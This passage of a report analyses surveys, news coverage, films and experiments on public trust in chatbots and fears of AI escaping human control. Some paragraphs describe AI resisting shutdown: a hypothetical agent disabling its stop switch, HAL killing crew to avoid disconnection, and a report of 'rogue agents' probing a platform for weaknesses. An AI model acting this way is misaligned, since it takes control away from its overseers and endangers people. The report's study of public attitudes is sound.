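Trust also depends on the task. *Most Americans don't trust AI, chatbots or search results* (Swenson and Sanders, 2024) quotes Jim Duggan, an Alabama business owner who used ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails but would never have trusted it on the presidential election. He said, "I just don't think AI produces truth", but he considered grammar and words concrete. A pollster who asked him about both trust and use would have recorded a heavy user who distrusted chatbots. Those answers are consistent, because an email draft can be good even if Duggan supplied every fact in it.

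Even on matters of fact, people can find an answer helpful without being sure it is right. A chatbot's explanation of a blood test, for example, may help a patient ask the doctor better questions. Speed and cost also matter. In Pew's June survey, 28% of adults said they used chatbots to get health information quickly, and 22% because chatbots were cheap or free. KFF found that 19% of those who used AI for health said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a doctor. Without AI, they may have had no answer at all. This would help explain why, according to Kikuchi and colleagues, 21% of the adults who were more concerned than excited about AI still used chatbots for health.

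Another possibility is that users trust themselves to catch the errors. In May 2026, KFF (2026) asked 2,480 adults whether they could tell true from false in health information from AI tools. 56% were confident that they could, as were 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly. In 2024 the figure for all adults was 42%, but that question covered information from chatbots in general, so the increase may be partly due to the wording. If people can spot the mistakes, it is sensible for them to use a source they only half trust. Testing whether they can requires experiments that give people wrong answers, because a poll only measures their confidence.

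Some people say they don't check AI answers. The largest source on this is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by University of Melbourne researchers with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to a summary in The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, even though only 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 70% thought regulation was needed. The summary also reported that 56% were making mistakes in their work because of AI.

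KPMG advises companies on adopting and governing AI, so it has a commercial interest in findings about careless use. This warrants some caution, although *Trust, Use and Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025), the study's Australian edition, states that the university team led the design, data collection and analysis.

The larger problem is combining the percentages, because the 46% covers people in general, while the figures on checking and mistakes presumably cover only people who use AI at work, who are likely to trust it more. So the study does not show that two-thirds of people rely on a machine they distrust. It is also unclear how often these workers failed to check AI output, or what kind of output it was. Accepting a tax calculation without checking it might be reckless in a way that accepting a reworded paragraph is not. Still, if 56% have made mistakes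 because of AI, some of the unchecked output must have done harm.

### Did people stop believing that machines are accurate?

In 2012, 73% of search engine users said that all or most of what they found was accurate or trustworthy. In 2023, 30% of adults trusted products like ChatGPT to be accurate. These figures don't establish that belief in machine accuracy fell, because the surveys asked different groups about different products.

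Pew asked only people who used search engines, while Marist asked everyone, but this explains only part of the gap. In 2012, 80% of US adults were online and 91% of those used search engines, which makes about 73% of all adults. Even if nobody outside that group trusted search results, about 53% of all adults thought that most of what search engines found was accurate. That is well above Marist's 30%, and also above the 38% in AP-NORC's 2023 poll who were at least somewhat confident in chatbots. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but people seem to have trusted chatbots less than an earlier public had trusted search engines.

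Distrust of chatbots did not necessarily mean a loss of faith in machines generally. In the 2024 AP-NORC poll, 40% said they would turn first to an internet search to check whether election news was true, and fewer than 1% said a chatbot. Morning Consult's respondents also preferred ordinary search for accuracy. The same public treated search and chatbots very differently at a single point in time, as would be expected if people were judging each kind of machine separately.

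It is harder to tell whether trust in search engines has declined since 2012. In 2024, 45% said that results from AI-assisted search engines were rarely or never based on facts, whereas in 2012 only 3% of searchers said that very little or none of what they found was accurate. The term "AI-assisted" could explain much of the difference, and so could a wider loss of trust in information. Between 2019 and 2024, the share who thought policymakers' decisions were rarely or never based on facts rose from 30% to 37%. Between 2020 and 2024, the share likely to consider information factual if scientists had verified it fell from 63% to 53%.

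None of these polls asked about the original belief that computers are infallible. Someone could still think a bank's computer is mostly error free, expect a chatbot to get dates wrong, and be right about both. The most likely interpretation is that the old belief did not collapse and that most people never extended it to chatbots. The main exception is the minority who use chatbots most, since nearly half of the frequent users in Pew's health survey rated the answers as highly accurate.

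## Surveys on machines escaping human control

People who expect a chatbot to get dates wrong may still fear that a smarter machine will one day take over. Pollsters usually measure this fear by asking whether AI threatens the human race, and in the autumn of 2026 most Americans said they were concerned that it might. The polls show less clearly what people think would happen, because people imagining very different disasters could give the same answer.

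### Rebellion, loss of control and misuse

A machine rebels if it has aims of its own and turns on people to pursue them, as the machines do in *The Terminator*. But a system can also escape control without having aims of its own. A company might tell an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to keep a website online no matter what. The agent might then disable the switch that engineers use to stop it, because stopping it would take the website down. In a case of misuse, the machine stays under someone's control, as when it follows a criminal's request to help attack a hospital's computers.

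Most poll questions about the dangers of AI combine harm by people using AI with harm by AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to separating them. In September 2026, 73% of US adults said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

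At least 40% of adults were therefore concerned about human survival but did not choose autonomous agents as the greater worry, though they may fear agents to a lesser degree. Neither the 73% nor the 33% measures how many Americans expect machines to turn on them. Even the 33% who chose agents may not all expect this, since an autonomous agent could do harm without hostile aims.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in the same month that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. "On their own" rules out misuse by humans, and "to harm people" suggests intent, but a respondent could easily have been thinking of the website agent.

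### Unease about robots in the 2000s

Psychologists had questionnaires on how people felt about robots before pollsters asked about extinction. The best known is the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, which Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues in Japan published in 2006. People rate their agreement with 14 statements on a five-point scale. Six statements are mostly about dealing with robots, including one about feeling nervous operating a robot in front of other people. Three are about feeling relaxed or friendly with robots, particularly ones that have emotions. The other five are about robots and society, including whether robots would be a bad influence on children, whether something bad might happen if they developed into living beings, and whether they will dominate society in future.

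Only the last two of these statements are close to the belief that machines will rebel. Researchers add up the answers within each group of statements, so a person can score high on the social group by worrying about children and overdependence. The scale is useful for comparing how uneasy people are, for instance before and after they meet a robot, but it doesn't measure what share of the public expects a revolt.

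### The "Scary Robots" survey

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked directly about machines gaining power. They surveyed 1,078 members of an online panel and weighted the answers to match the UK population. The 85% who had heard of AI went on to the other questions, starting with how they would describe AI to a friend.

Of the 622 people who answered that question, 42% gave a definition of AI that the researchers considered plausible, involving computers that did something like thinking, learning or deciding. Another 25% mentioned robots. The researchers worried that people who picture AI as robots will think about armed killer robots and overlook biased algorithms. The worry is reasonable, but they did not report whether the people who mentioned robots were more afraid of AI than the rest.

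The researchers then gave respondents a definition of AI and showed them eight claims, four meant as hopes and four as matching fears. Respondents said which claims they had heard before, and rated each from 1 to 10 for how concerned or excited it made them and for how likely it was. The researchers counted only the three scores at either end of each scale:

| AI might... | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
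|---|---|---|---|
| let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |
| make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| make people over-reliant and replace them | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
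| enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |

The last claim was one of the best known, and only 7% were excited by it. At least 15% were concerned about it without rating it likely, which is sensible because a harmful outcome can be worth worrying about even if it isn't likely. Cave and colleagues write that most respondents thought it likely to come true, but in their own figures only 30% rated it likely, while 16% rated it unlikely and the other 54% were somewhere in the middle or gave no rating.

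The researchers named this fear "Uprising" and described it as people's own AI-enabled power turning on them. But the statement that respondents judged did not mention an uprising. Someone could agree that computers will become more powerful than people and mean that computers will be better at most jobs, or that whoever owns them will be hard to resist. The 30% is therefore at best an upper limit on how many confidently expected a rebellion.

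### Whether the fear has grown

Two American telephone polls provide the best evidence that worry rose before the chatbot era had properly begun. Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) asked how worried people were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44% in April 2015 to 55% in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. Both polls used identical wording and random samples, and the rise is larger than sampling error would explain.

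Other answers hardly changed. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good to society fell from 42% to 41%, and the share who thought it would hurt jobs and the economy rose from 72% to 73%. People had apparently become more worried about extinction without becoming more pessimistic about AI in general.

The order of the questions may explain part of this. In 2023, interviewers asked about society and jobs, then about ChatGPT, including whether students would cheat with it, and later about the human race. The ChatGPT questions, which were not in the 2015 survey, could have made AI seem more powerful or more sinister just before people said how worried they were. But interviewers also asked about robotic nurses and nuclear plant safety after the ChatGPT questions, and views on those barely changed, so question order is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

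Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reported a British Science Association survey from about the same time as the first of these polls, which found that 36% of the British public believed AI posed a threat to humanity's long-term survival. Robohub complained that the association had not linked to the full survey. The country and the question also differ from those in the American polls, so the 36% figure does not belong on the same trend line.

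Since 2023 the polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of an unusually large sample of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned, and YouGov (2023) found 43% that November. By the end of 2024 the share had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing publication. YouGov (2025) reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. The fall is too large to be due to chance. The rise in 2025 is closer to the margin of error, and it only returned the share to its late 2023 level.

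Worry about extinction fell during a period when millions of people were getting used to chatbots.

Opinion has since shifted partly along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while it barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The overall figure must have risen too, unless moderates became much less worried.

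Few other survey series exist. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on public opinion and identified the lack of high-quality tracking studies as one of the main gaps in that research. Our World in Data, a research publication, also calls long-run, comparable opinion data on AI rare.

### How the wording changes the answer

Polls that seem to be about the same fear give very different results:

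| Date | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | AI "could eventually pose a threat" to the human race's existence | 55% worried |
| April 2023 | AI "will cause the end of the human race" | 46% concerned |
| May 2023 | AI poses risks to humanity | 61% agreed |
| May–June 2026 | Humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% thought it likely |
| September 2026 | Advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |
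| September 2026 | Future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% concerned |

The May 2023 result is from a Reuters poll of 4,415 adults, described in HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity*. A person could agree about "risks to humanity" while thinking of job losses or fake news rather than extinction. The words "could potentially" make it even easier to agree, because someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can still be concerned about it. Agreeing is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that extinction is likely.

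The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Some people will answer based on how likely they think the end of the human race is, and others based on how bad it would be.

The result depends just as much on which answers are added together. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the poll behind the 63%, which Public First conducted for Politico among 2,064 adults. The figure combines the 17% who called the destruction of humanity almost certain, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. The first two groups total 37%, so the headline's majority depends on including the moderate group.

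These polls were taken months apart, with alarming news in between, especially in 2026, so wording doesn't explain all the differences in the table. The three results from early 2023 are the fairest comparison, and they span 15 percentage points.

It is also unclear how much of the concern is about AI specifically. When another YouGov survey asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI, 41% of Americans were concerned, close to the 43% who were concerned about AI in June 2025. Some of the 41% were no doubt thinking of nuclear weapons. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

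Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" that mentioned benefits, but also said that it could outmaneuver human organizations and that critics warned of extreme risks. When they then rated possible reasons for not developing it, 66% considered extinction a good reason, 66% considered AI becoming impossible to control a good reason, and 65% said the same of power being concentrated in whoever created it.

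This survey is rare in listing loss of control and human power as separate items, but respondents hardly distinguished between them. They were also judging whether extinction would be a good reason not to develop the technology, which they could do without thinking it at all likely. Strangely, 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to develop it. A few may have meant this, but more probably many lost track of the negative in the question.

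### Films or reasonable judgement?

An obvious explanation for these answers is that people are repeating what they have seen in films. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, seemed to support this when, in an interview about an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, he brought up *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *64% of Americans say AI is developing too fast*).

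However, few people mention films when they describe AI in their own words. Only 14 people did so in the "Scary Robots" survey, and two of them named *The Terminator*. In Pew's 2026 survey, 8% thought first of robots or science fiction. This is only weak evidence against the influence of films, because people often forget where they got an idea.

*The Terminator* came out in 1984, so it cannot explain by itself why Americans became more worried between 2015 and 2023. It also doesn't explain why the views of liberals and conservatives, who have presumably seen much the same films, diverged after 2023. President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, and some people may be taking their view of AI from the politicians they support.

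Alternatively, people may be making a reasonable judgement that many specialists share. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. The Express Tribune reported that by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slowing the development of advanced AI. About half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction sincerely believed it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. People can see a moderate risk because AI developers say there is one, without having a theory of how AI works, just as they can worry about a pandemic without understanding virology.

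The same newspaper also reported that OpenAI's "rogue agents" had probed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack. People who had read that report and told pollsters that AI might escape control were basing their answer on news rather than films.

Surveys give mixed evidence on whether people fear AI because they know little about it. In the 2015 poll, Monmouth University Polling Institute found that 28% of college graduates were worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence, compared with 54% of people with a high school education or less. At the time, the computer scientist Richard Scherl reassured readers that there was "still a huge gap" between machines and human-level intelligence. In both 2015 and 2023, however, people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were about as worried as those who had heard less. By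 late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more worried than the public as a whole (49% to 36%).

Perhaps informed opinion changed as the machines improved. But education and self-rated knowledge are different things.

The Future of Life Institute's poll used a test of knowledge instead. Among respondents with high scores, 79% considered extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. But the test partly measured the fear itself, because respondents gained points for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Both answers may well be correct, but people who give them will naturally be more worried about losing control, whatever else they know.

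Theusch's comments show how the two explanations may both be true. He used a film to describe the danger and then said, "I don't know where it's going to land", which fairly summarizes what many researchers think. A film can help someone picture a disaster that they have other reasons to take seriously. Pollsters measure how worried people are but almost never ask why, so polls cannot show how often this happens.

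### Whether people raise it themselves

Far fewer people express this fear when nobody suggests it to them. In the "Scary Robots" survey, 7.7% of those who described AI in their own words expressed anxiety about it, many with a single word such as "creepy". One person worried that "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over". A few minutes later, after the survey raised the idea of computers becoming more powerful than people, 45% were concerned.

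When people give their own reasons for worry, they tend to name more ordinary problems, such as inaccurate information in the Civiqs poll. In YouGov's open interviews in the UK, conducted by an AI interviewer, 32% of people brought up misuse and online harms such as fraud, scams and deepfakes. Theusch worried most that self-driving trucks would take his job.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high, only about 2% did both. People who thought AI would probably end humanity were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a priority.

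They may have said "likely" as a quick answer to an odd question, without really meaning it. But it would be too harsh to say that none of them care. A voter may expect extinction in a hundred years and still put this month's rent first. Others may see no point in ranking a problem they cannot affect. In the British survey, 61.8% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and Theusch said much the same about himself.

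The voters also answered before that September's warnings and polls. The fear may have become more prominent since then, but the later polls can't show whether it has, because the pollsters raised the subject themselves.

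## News and fiction, and whether they change what people believe

People rarely mention films when they explain what they think of AI, but they may have got some of their ideas from films or news reports. Researchers have catalogued the hopes and fears in both, and a few have tested whether showing people different messages about AI changes their beliefs.

### HAL 9000

HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, combines all three beliefs. HAL runs a spaceship, chats politely with the crew and beats one of them at chess. HAL also voices the belief that computers are infallible. *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), a humorous article about film computers, quotes its boast that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake and that they are all "foolproof and incapable of error". When HAL then seems to make a mistake by reporting a fault in the ship's antenna, it attributes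 the discrepancy to "human error".

When the two astronauts on duty discuss disconnecting HAL, HAL reads their lips. It kills one of them outside the ship and cuts off life support to three hibernating crew members. The film leaves HAL's motives unclear. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, HAL's general task of reporting information accurately conflicts with its orders to hide the mission's true purpose from the two astronauts, and killing the crew would remove the need to lie to them.

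In the novel, HAL's rebellion is partly obedience. People gave HAL two conflicting orders, and it finds a way to satisfy both by killing people. So there was a human error after all, though it had nothing to do with the antenna. Someone who has only seen the film could easily come away with a simpler story, in which a clever machine kills people to save itself.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought HAL's supposed infallibility was the weakest point in the story. HAL's programming is heuristic, so it takes shortcuts instead of checking every possibility. HAL could therefore be extremely reliable and still sometimes miss the right answer. Dennett (2020) points out in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* that the mathematician Alan Turing had noticed the problem by 1946, when he wrote that a machine expected to be infallible "cannot also be intelligent".

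Two of the "Scary Robots" researchers also reviewed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines. They found four hopes, each with a matching fear, and used these as the eight claims in their survey. In one pair, people hope AI will give them power over others but fear it will turn against them, as HAL does.

None of the eight is about a machine that is simply wrong, although an apparent mistake is central to HAL's story. If the list is a fair guide, people who learn about AI from fiction get much more practice imagining machines with too much power than machines that confidently get a fact wrong, such as the year a poet died.

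Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that popular culture had polarised views of AI and distracted the public from what the technology could do at the time. They may be right, but interviews with experts don't measure what audiences learn about AI from films.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

Dennett kept a newspaper cutting from December 1981 about a robotic arm in a Japanese factory. A repairman had not followed the instructions for shutting the arm down, and it pushed him against another machine, which crushed him. Machines kill workers somewhere every day, so Dennett wondered why a newspaper in Philadelphia had reported this accident. He thought it was because people imagined a robot might have a mind, and perhaps evil intentions.

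For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched the more than three million articles the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016. They extracted more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future, and marked which of a list of specific hopes and concerns it contained.

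AI coverage reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the study period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. A newspaper can print more stories about losing control of AI while most of its AI coverage is still about subjects such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

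Some of this coverage reported scientists' worries. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control, and one from 2015 about the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. They also found that the newspaper's tag for science fiction was most strongly associated with AI in the early 1990s, well before the fear of losing control became common. So the increase in that fear probably didn't come just from more articles about films.

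The size of the increase is uncertain, however, because only 231 mentions of losing control appeared in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. The share for the 1980s must therefore be based on very few articles, and a handful more could have changed the comparison considerably.

The labelling rule adds another uncertainty, because Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if just one of the three workers had ticked it. They tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, by checking every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked. They found that 81% of those paragraphs expressed the concern. Requiring two workers to tick it would have removed all the false labels, but also 41% of the genuine ones.

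If the rule worked equally well for loss of control, about 187 of the 231 mentions were genuine. The researchers did not test it on that concern, though, so it may not have. Their examples of losing control were Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films, and the film *Ex Machina*, so workers may have ticked paragraphs that only described a plot. False labels would distort the trend only if they became more or less common over the years, and nobody checked whether they did.

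The list of seven concerns included lost jobs, killer robots and cyborg soldiers, but not AI giving people wrong information. The closest concern, that AI was progressing too slowly, peaked in 1988. The study is therefore useful for tracing the belief that machines will rebel, but it offers almost no evidence about the belief that they are infallible.

### Coverage after ChatGPT

AI became a much bigger news story after November 2022. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. They used frame semantics, in which software labels the kind of situation a sentence describes and the role each person or thing plays in it. In a sentence about artists warning against AI images, for example,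 the word "warning" marks the situation, the artists are the speakers and the images are the topic.

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger-related situation | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related share of all labelled situations | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Sentences that give AI a human-like role, such as thinking or speaking | 3.22% | 2.33% |

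The increase in the second row may be partly an effect of length. The average article mentioned AI 8.8 times before the release and 11.8 times after it, so later articles had more chances to mention danger. The third row also rose, and it does not have this problem. Warnings in particular grew to as much as three times their earlier share of the total.

To find out what the danger was, two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. In many of the others, AI was helping to fight some other danger, or the sentence was balanced. Part of the growth came from mentions of particular misuses such as fraud, and part from unexplained references to "AI risks". Neither kind described machines rebelling, though a reader could take an unexplained warning to mean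 almost anything, including a rebellious computer like HAL.

The volume of coverage changed much more than its tone. By these figures, the sites went from publishing about 50 articles a month that touched on danger to about 377. Human-like descriptions became rarer as a share of sentences, but their number rose from 190 to 1,011, so a regular reader probably saw more of them.

The mix of news sites also changed. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection dated from before the release, and the five Indian sites had published very little about AI until then. Some of the change in tone may therefore come from outlets that had just started covering AI, rather than from outlets that changed how they covered it.

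Smaller studies also found critical coverage. In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues read 74 opinion pieces about AI in Swedish newspapers and found more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards. They classed concrete, present problems as short-term, and hypothetical scenarios and threats to humanity's existence as long-term. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* covered reporting in leading American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers between June 2020 and September 2023. It described fascination with systems like ChatGPT, but also more tension and uncertainty about AI than complaints about media hype usually suggest.

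Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, gathered 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to identify and classify the harms the articles described. Social, economic and environmental risks received the most attention. Risks from how people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much, received less.

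They also found that right-leaning outlets in the United States wrote most about malicious people misusing AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about social, economic and environmental harm. This difference does not explain why liberals in the YouGov polls became more worried about extinction while conservatives did not, because neither group of outlets wrote most about AI escaping control.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures, draws many of its sources from newspapers. Allaham and colleagues retrieved 2,724 articles from it about 529 incidents. Because the database is not a sample of all news, it cannot show whether errors have become a larger part of what people read about AI. A count of danger-related words will also miss many stories about AI errors, since an article about a chatbot that invented a restaurant might not contain any of those words.

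### Why coverage is a weak guide to belief

Fast and Horvitz used the New York Times as a proxy for public opinion because no other collection of texts went back so far. But the newspaper's readers are not typical of the public, and its articles record what journalists and their sources thought was worth printing. Editors may be responding to worries their readers already have, or editors and readers may both be reacting to the same event, as many did when they first tried ChatGPT.

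To see whether their result held outside the newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on their labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts that mentioned artificial intelligence. Between 2010 and 2015, talk of losing control of AI followed a similar trend there. Ordinary users wrote these posts, but people who post about AI on Reddit are an unusual group, and many may have been discussing the same news stories.

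Even when the news influences people, it may not change their beliefs. The classic theory of agenda-setting, as Bruinsma and colleagues summarise it, is that the media influence what people think about more than what they think. In Sweden, issues that received more coverage tended to become more important to the public. Under this theory, a person could think about AI every day and still consider a robot uprising absurd.

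The dates do not fit a simple link between alarming news and fear either. In Monmouth's polls, worry about extinction had already risen by January 2023, before most of the post-ChatGPT coverage that Ryazanov and colleagues collected and before the two best-known public warnings. Those were the Future of Life Institute's open letter in March 2023, which called for a pause in AI development, and a statement on the risk of extinction in May, which leading AI scientists and company heads signed. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction then fell until the end of 2024. News coverage may have influenced opinion, but other things clearly did too.

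### Experiments with headlines

An experiment can isolate the effect of a message by randomly choosing who sees it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, most of them American and the rest British. Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI destroying humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines differed in content but not in style.

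The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four moving up by one point. Some people in the third experiment used a ten-point scale instead. Their ratings rose by an average of 0.31 points, but after correcting for the number of tests they had run, the researchers could not rule out chance.

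The effect on what people thought AI could do was small, and it was measured right after they had read five alarming headlines in a row, so it may have faded by the next morning. But people in the control group had lived through the news of 2023 and had probably seen similar headlines already, so the experiments may underestimate how much such stories affect someone who has never encountered the idea.

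The question was also unclear. People had to judge how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and a person can think AI is capable of causing a problem without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions on how likely each outcome was and how serious it would be.

The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is causing now, as some critics argue. They showed no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline, and the larger third experiment showed no such drop. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe.

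Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) work for advocacy and communications organisations and want the public to act on AI risk. They use results of this kind to argue, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that the results support this. It would also fit The Argument's poll, in which few of the voters who expected AI to end humanity treated it as a priority.

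### Experiments with videos

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested messages about what AI is, rather than headlines about what it might do. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were all under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. In between, one explained how language models produce text (the machine video), another described the tasks they are good for (the tool video), and the third presented them as possible social companions with intentions of their own.

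Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities. The researchers sorted the capacities into three groups based on the answers. Those who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else for the group labelled cognitive, such as knowing and remembering things (5.00 against 4.47), and for the group labelled emotional (2.15 against 1.62). Ratings for bodily capacities, such as feeling tired, hardly differed.

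The "emotional" group of capacities matters most for belief in an AI rebellion because, despite its name, it included intentions, free will and self-awareness. The companion video made participants a little more willing to attribute these capacities to language models, but their average rating of 2.15 was still close to the bottom of the scale. The researchers did not ask whether participants had become more afraid of AI.

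People trusted the output of language models most after watching the tool video (4.77) and least after watching the companion video (4.31). The other two groups fell in between, so it is unclear whether the tool video raised trust, the companion video lowered it, or both. A machine can evidently seem more like a person without seeming more reliable.

The videos may also have strengthened the belief that machines follow instructions literally. People who had watched the tool or machine video were more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.39 and 5.15, against 4.70 for those who had watched nothing). This is confidence in their own skill as much as in the machine's obedience, but a person who thinks of a chatbot as a tool may well expect it to do exactly what it is told.

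In August 2025 the researchers showed the same videos to a new group of 604 people and then tested their behavior. The participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a made-up language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of its answers, including both right and wrong ones, contradicted themselves. One answer stated that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there was completely banned.

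Participants chose the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the video they had watched made no detectable difference to this overall figure. But the machine video did make people warier of contradictions:

| Agreed with Theta when its answer was | All participants | After the machine video |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 85% | 87% |
| Self-contradictory | 62% | 57% |

This result is encouraging evidence that explaining how chatbots work could make people more careful. Most people in the Searchlight survey did not know how a chatbot produces its answers, and a short video is an easy way to explain it. But the benefit was narrow. Participants agreed with Theta 80% of the time when it was wrong and 71% of the time when it was right, a gap that could be chance. They could spot an answer that contradicted itself but not a false answer that was consistent, and the machine video did not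 change that.

The two experiments shared ten questions about mental capacities, which also allows a rare comparison over time. Between November 2024 and August 2025, the average rating for cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while the rating for intentions, free will and the like stayed at about 2.2. People may have been less impressed by chatbots once they knew them better, or the groups may have differed because the researchers recruited the first partly by how much people knew about AI and the second by how often they used it.

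The second experiment offers some evidence that experience matters. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already worked through Theta's answers rated the cognitive capacities 5.41 on average, compared with 5.83 for those who had not yet seen the answers. The difference was similar among people who had watched the tool video. Theta contradicted itself far more often than a real chatbot would, so ordinary use might lower people's opinion more slowly, or not at all.

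## How users explain the machine in interviews and metaphors

In interviews, people explain the machine in their own words, whereas surveys about chatbots give them explanations to choose from, and participants in the video experiments heard one from a narrator. Interviewers can also ask what follows from an explanation, such as who is to blame when the machine gets something wrong. Most of these interview studies involve about 20 people, so they can show that an explanation exists and how someone reasons from it, but not how common it is.

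### Whom people blamed before chatbots

In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) studied whether people who blame the computer really mean it. They interviewed 29 male computer science students in California for an hour and a half each. The students judged two imaginary cases. In one, a computer error gave a cancer patient too much radiation. In the other, a computer error led a system for rating job seekers to reject a qualified worker.

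On average, 21% of the students, or about six people, consistently blamed the computer itself. Whether the system ran alone or under someone's supervision made no detectable difference, though with so few students only a large difference would have shown up.

Students meant different things when they blamed a computer and when they blamed a person. When they blamed the computer, 96% of their reasons were that it had played a part in causing the harm. When they blamed people, 80% of their reasons were that someone had fallen short of a reasonable standard, for example through negligence. A driver can likewise blame a crash on faulty brakes without thinking the brakes were negligent.

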